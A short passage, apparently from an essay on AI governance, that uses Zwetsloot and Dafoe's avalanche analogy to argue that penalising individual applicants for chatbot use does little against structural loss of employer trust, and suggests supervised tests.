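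Holding individuals accountable also does little about structural effects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Penalising one applicant for using a chatbot would not persuade employers to trust applications again. Employers might learn more from a short supervised test, which they could introduce without finding any applicant at fault.
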